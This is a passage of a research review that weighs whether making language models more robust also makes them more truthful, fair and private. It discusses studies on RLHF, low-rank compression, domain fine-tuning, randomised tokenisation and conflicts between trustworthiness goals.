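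The percentages also depend on where the reward model's scale has its zero, which is arbitrary. A reward model learns from comparisons, so only the differences between its scores are meaningful, and adding a constant to every score would change the percentages but not the ranking of the answers. If every score were 10 points lower, the losses for Llama, Alpaca and Beaver would be 14.0%, 10.7% and 14.3%, and supervised fine-tuning would seem to improve robustness. If every score were 50 points higher, the losses would be 2.4%, 3.3% and 5.1%, and each stage would seem to reduce robustness. The losses in points don't depend on the zero and do rise at each stage, but a pretrained model that answers badly to begin with has less room to get worse.

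The Llama 2 comparison can't separate the two kinds of fine-tuning, because the chat model went through both. The result also depends on the strength of the perturbation. The chat model lost less than the pretrained one when 10% of the question was altered (1.81% against 2.85%), but more when 33% was altered (8.83% against 6.11%). Misspellings accounted for all of the difference at 33%.

Some misspellings changed the question. When "what is the meaning of veronica in english?" became "what ismthe meaning of vejonica in engligh?", Beaver described a Serbian village called Vejonica, and its score fell by 28%. A human reader might not have recognised the name Veronica in the misspelled question either.

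The choice of judge may also have affected Beaver's result. Wang et al. used Beaver's own reward model, so Beaver's high score on the original questions may come partly from being trained to give answers that this model scores highly. That advantage could shrink when the questions look unusual. Even so, Beaver scored higher than Alpaca on every set of altered questions. By this measure, a user who makes typos would still get better answers from Beaver, though it is the less robust model.

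The pattern for harmlessness was different. Wang et al. used a second model to rate how harmful the same answers were. On altered questions, the harm score rose by 6.20% for the pretrained Llama2-7B but by only 0.34% for its chat version, which also had the lower harm score on the original questions. In the other family, Beaver was less harmful than Llama-7B on the original questions, but its harm score rose by 7.55% on the altered ones, while Llama-7B's fell by 0.90%. Within this one study, RLHF models could therefore be more or less robust than their pretrained versions, depending on the model family and the quality being scored. Wang et al. caution that they did not design their perturbations to provoke harmful answers.

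### What RLHF does to the other dimensions

Under the intervention version of the claim, if RLHF lowers robustness, it should also lower truthfulness, fairness and privacy. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) measured toxicity, stereotypical bias, machine ethics, truthfulness and privacy in models aligned with general-purpose preference data. They found that RLHF doesn't automatically make a model more trustworthy and often makes it less so. They did not test robustness, so their results can't show whether it fell in the same models.

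In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) measured both robustness and privacy in the pretrained ("base") and chat versions of Llama 2. To test privacy, they gave each model 200 tokens that preceded an email address in the Enron emails, a large public collection of real company messages, and checked whether the model produced the address. Their leakage rate is the average of three rates: how often the model recovered the whole address, the part before the @ sign, and the part after it.

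To test robustness, they measured how much accuracy fell on text that attack programs had altered to make models fail. The three tasks were judging sentiment, recognising duplicate questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

| Measure | Base 7B | Chat 7B | Base 13B | Chat 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage of training emails | 2.12% | 0.00% | 1.91% | 0.02% |
| Refusals to give any address | 0.07% | 77.11% | 0.24% | 58.09% |
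| Accuracy points lost, sentiment | 0.1 | 22.1 | 18.8 | 41.6 |
| Accuracy points lost, duplicate questions | 9.9 | 34.5 | 37.5 | 32.6 |
| Accuracy points lost, sentence pairs | 4.7 | 17.7 | 6.8 | 31.4 |

The chat models leaked far less and were less robust in five of the six comparisons. This is the opposite of what the intervention version predicts. Both differences have plausible explanations that don't involve a direct link between robustness and privacy. Chat training taught the models to refuse, which protects email addresses. It also made them better at the three tasks on ordinary text, which gave them more accuracy to lose.

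In contrast, further training on mathematics or programming increased the four Llama 2 models' loss of accuracy under attack in 17 of 24 comparisons. Leakage from the chat models also grew but stayed low. After mathematical training, Chat 13B's leakage rose from 0.02% to 0.71%, and its refusals fell from 58% to 36%. Robustness and privacy therefore declined together, which fits the claim, but the drop in refusals explains the increased leakage at least as well as the drop in robustness does.

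### Compressing a model

The main experiment by Asante and colleagues tested what happens when a developer compresses a model to make it cheaper to run. A language model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Low-rank factorization approximates an n × m matrix W by the product of two thinner ones:

W ≈ U × (ΣVᵀ), where U is n × r and ΣVᵀ is r × m

The method breaks an n × m matrix into patterns, ranks them by strength (their "singular values"), and discards all but the r strongest. This reduces the number of stored values from nm to r(n + m). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 512, it falls from 16.8 million to 4.2 million.

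Asante and colleagues used three versions of this method. SVD keeps the strongest patterns, FWSVD accounts for how important each weight is, and BASEL selects patterns by what they represent. The table compares the pretrained Llama 2 13B with copies that kept 50% of the total singular values. Personal details here are names, phone numbers and similar information that a user gave earlier in the conversation.

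| Measure (lower is better) | Original | BASEL | FWSVD | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy points lost under attack, average of three tasks | 21.0 | 10.3 | 22.2 | 8.8 |
| Leakage of training emails | 1.91% | 0.03% | 0.35% | 0.02% |
| Personal details disclosed, no examples in the prompt | 5.7% | 42.4% | 49.2% | 56.6% |
| Personal details disclosed, after examples of refusal | 3.3% | 27.3% | 25.1% | 29.2% |
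| Personal details disclosed, after examples of disclosure | 33.5% | 32.6% | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| Gap between groups in favourable predictions | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 2.17% |
| Gap between groups in correct or false favourable predictions | 0.05% | 0.07% | 16.67% | 2.78% |

Compression generally improved robustness and reduced leakage of training data, but it weakened the protection of personal details and often reduced fairness. Asante and colleagues conclude that developers should check these effects separately, because accuracy alone doesn't reveal them. Taken at face value, the results support the idea that making a model more robust also protects memorised data, but count against the idea that it improves fairness or privacy in conversation.

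The robustness gain is uncertain, however. The nine compressed copies, including some that kept 70% or 30% of the total, lost less accuracy under attack than the original in 19 of 27 comparisons. But a small loss could mean that the model had little accuracy left to lose. For example, a model that calls every film review positive is right about half the time on a balanced test and keeps that score under any attack.

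Some results suggest this happened. The SVD copy was 3 points more accurate on attacked sentence pairs than on normal ones. When Asante and colleagues compressed Qwen-2.5 7B the same way, its loss on duplicate questions fell from 63.4 points to 0.02. On moral questions with two possible answers, the compressed Llama models that kept 50% were right only about 13% of the time without examples in the prompt, while guessing would be right half the time. That is hard to explain unless the models had stopped answering the questions properly.

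Theory also suggests that compression could improve robustness by lowering a matrix's condition number, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. Earlier research links lower condition numbers to greater resistance to attack. For example, a matrix with singular values of 10, 5, 1 and 0.1 has a condition number of 100, and discarding the two smallest values reduces it to 2. This may partly explain the measured gain in robustness, but the theory can't show how much of that gain was real.

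The privacy gain for training data is more convincing. Asante and colleagues list the original model's leakage as 3.99% in their comparison with compressed models, but that row matches the figures for the copy trained on mathematics, and a separate table gives 1.91% for the original. Every compressed copy leaked less than 0.8%, so compression reduced leakage under either baseline. The compressed copies rarely refused to give an address, which suggests that they had lost the memorised details rather than become more likely to withhold them.

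For the disclosure of personal details, Asante and colleagues argue that compression damages the internal signal that makes a model refuse. If this signal is a vector with a component λₖ along each pattern k, and compression keeps only the strongest r′ patterns, the squared length of the lost part is:

lost part = Σ λₖ², summed over the discarded patterns (k > r′)

If the components are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.33, discarding the last two removes about 36% of the total. Lost refusals cannot fully explain why the compressed copies disclosed more. Without examples in the prompt, the original model refused only 2.4% of the time, so there were few refusals to lose, yet disclosure rose from 5.7% to between 26% and 57% across the compressed copies. When the prompt included examples of refusal, an SVD copy that kept 70% of the total refused as often as the original (49%) but disclosed details in 23.6% of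 cases, compared with 3.3% for the original.

The fairness test asked the models to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Groups such as men and women should receive favourable predictions at similar rates, and the second gap in the table accounts for their real incomes. The original model's near-perfect scores may not indicate fairness, because a model that makes the same prediction for everyone also has gaps of zero. BASEL's scores barely changed at 50%, but at 30% its gaps were 8.3% and 18.7%. As with robustness, these figures are hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the predictions were.

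### Adapting small models to new subjects

Developers often train a general model further on one subject, such as medicine or law. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) tested the effects of this in 216 training runs. The runs covered every combination of three models (1 to 2.6 billion parameters), three subjects, four training strategies, and ordinary or deliberately altered training data, with each combination repeated three times. The study measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, scoring each model by the share of probability it gave to true answers. It also sent each model 200 harmful requests and counted how many the model failed to refuse.

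The table shows changes after ordinary training, in percentage points. The first figure in each cell is the change in truthfulness, and the second is the change in the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse.

| Model | Healthcare | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | −6.9 / +10.3 | −0.8 / +0.7 | −5.6 / +2.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.6 / +4.8 | +2.2 / +1.7 | +2.1 / +2.7 |
| TinyLlama 1B | −0.7 / −3.0 | −0.4 / −0.2 | −2.0 / −0.2 |

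Gemma became less truthful and slightly less safe whichever subject it was trained on, but the same training on law or finance made Llama more truthful, while it refused slightly fewer harmful requests. TinyLlama refused no harmful requests even before training, so its refusal rate couldn't fall. An experiment on a single model could have suggested either that truthfulness and safety move together or that they don't.

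The experiment with altered training data comes closer to testing the claim. Paramkusham changed 60% of the examples by adding a misleading sentence and then, depending on the source, reordering the answer options, changing the label or adding a sentence that contradicted the right conclusion. Learning to ignore such distractions might make a model more robust, which should also make it more truthful if the intervention version of the claim is right. But truthfulness differed by at most 1 percentage point between models trained on ordinary and altered data, in no consistent direction. A check for social bias showed no consistent difference either, but its 100 questions were too few to detect a change of less than about 10 points.

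These results are weak evidence against the claim because the experiment doesn't show that the altered data made the models more robust. Paramkusham used altered questions to test the models trained on altered data and ordinary questions to test the others, so the two groups' scores on the subject itself aren't comparable. Some of the changed labels in the finance data were also wrong, which could have cancelled out a benefit.

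In this study, a side effect of training distorted the measurement of refusals. The scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't", typed with a straight apostrophe. After training on law, Llama often wrote its refusals with a curly apostrophe, so the program counted them as compliance. The first version of the paper therefore reported that Llama failed to refuse 70% of harmful requests. The corrected figure is 10%, compared with 8.5% before training.

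Repeated runs can also differ greatly. One of the strategies mixed the finance data with examples from a collection of human preferences to try to preserve refusals. In three runs that differed only in their random starting point, Gemma failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 69.5% of harmful requests. Much of this "safety" data was helpful answers rather than refusals. When Paramkusham trained Gemma on such data alone, the share of harmful requests it didn't refuse rose from 1.5% to 24.5%.

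### Training for robustness directly

A better test of the intervention version would start with training that reliably makes a model more robust. One promising method varies how software splits text into tokens. The word "revolution" might normally be a single token, but it can also be split into "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". The text stays the same, so its meaning does too, but the model receives different input. In all eight models whose layers they ranked, Asante and colleagues found that attacks on the text most disturbed the influence of the first layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers.

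Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, trained copies of a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters on questions about the letters in words. One copy, the control, always received the usual tokens, and others received randomly chosen splits. The random-split copies in the table used a method called Uniform-K, which fixes the number of splits and chooses with equal probability among all the ways to split the text that many times.

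| Training | Accuracy with usual tokens | Change with random splits |
|---|---|---|
| Usual tokens only | 94.0% | −29.8 points |
| Some random splits (Uniform-K) | 93.8% | −4.8 points |
| Many random splits (Uniform-K) | 94.8% | +2.8 points |

Varied training also helped against an algorithm that searched for the most damaging split. Accuracy under this attack was 6.1% for the control and 69.6% for a copy trained with Uniform-K. This is strong evidence that training can make a model much more robust to token changes without reducing its accuracy on ordinary prompts.

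Accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly rose either, but at 94% it had little room to improve. So the result doesn't show whether robustness training would make a less accurate model more truthful. The experiment also didn't measure fairness or privacy.

Changing the prompt instead of the model had a smaller effect. Steger and colleagues gave a larger Llama model ten solved examples with randomly split tokens before each question. On the letter questions, accuracy rose from 72.3% to 80.7% with split tokens and from 83.8% to 86.4% with the usual tokens. On six sets of more general questions, the gains with split tokens were mostly small, and accuracy with the usual tokens sometimes fell slightly. So robustness and accuracy can improve together on one task but not on others.

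### Cresswell's argument that improvements conflict

Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, argues that methods for improving one aspect of trustworthiness often harm another. He considers fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty measurement, and gives examples of harm in both directions for every pair. He concludes that developers should plan for all the relevant aspects together and check them all after each change. If he is right, making a model more robust will often fail to make it more trustworthy in other ways.

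Most of his examples involving robustness concern classifiers and adversarial training. For a training example x with the correct label y, this method searches for a nearby input that the model handles as badly as possible:

x† = the input within distance ε of x that maximises the loss on y

The model then trains on x† with the same label. Cresswell cites several studies in which this widened the differences in accuracy between classes, partly because some classes are harder to learn than others. For privacy, he cites an experiment in which all six defences tested made it easier for an attacker to work out whether a particular example had been in the training data, probably because adversarial training increases the influence of individual examples on the model.

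The fairness examples apply only loosely to language models, because a difference in accuracy between two classes of image isn't the same as recommending lower salaries to women. But a related problem could arise if robustness training helped some users more than others. For example, training on misspelt standard English might help its speakers far more than speakers of other dialects, which would raise average robustness but widen the gap between groups.

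The privacy mechanism seems more likely to carry over. If a developer trains a language model on ten paraphrases of each document to make it robust to rewording, any phone number in the document also appears ten times in the training data. Repetition increases memorisation, so the model could become both more robust and more likely to leak the number. Removing personal data before making the paraphrases would avoid this. However, the cited experiment only measured whether someone could work out that a record was in the training data, which doesn't mean that the model will reveal the record's contents.

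Methods that protect privacy can reduce robustness or fairness. One cause is that differentially private training limits each example's influence on the model. Suppose the limit is 1, a typical example has an influence of 0.8, and an example from a poorly represented group has an influence of 4 because the model still handles it badly. The limit reduces the 4 to 1 and leaves the 0.8 unchanged, so the model learns much less from the example it most needs. Language models can be trained with the same method, so this conflict between privacy and fairness could well affect them too. The evidence that private training reduces robustness is less clear, and Cresswell cites a study that found the opposite.

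He deliberately selected harmful interactions, so his examples can't show how often such conflicts occur. He acknowledges that some interactions are beneficial, such as when carefully chosen fairness methods also support robustness. Truthfulness isn't among his five aspects, although he notes that adversarial training seems to reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. In the experiment by Steger and colleagues, however, varied tokenisation greatly increased robustness while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 94%. The compression results fit his argument better, because the same change reduced leakage of training data but increased disclosure of personal details.
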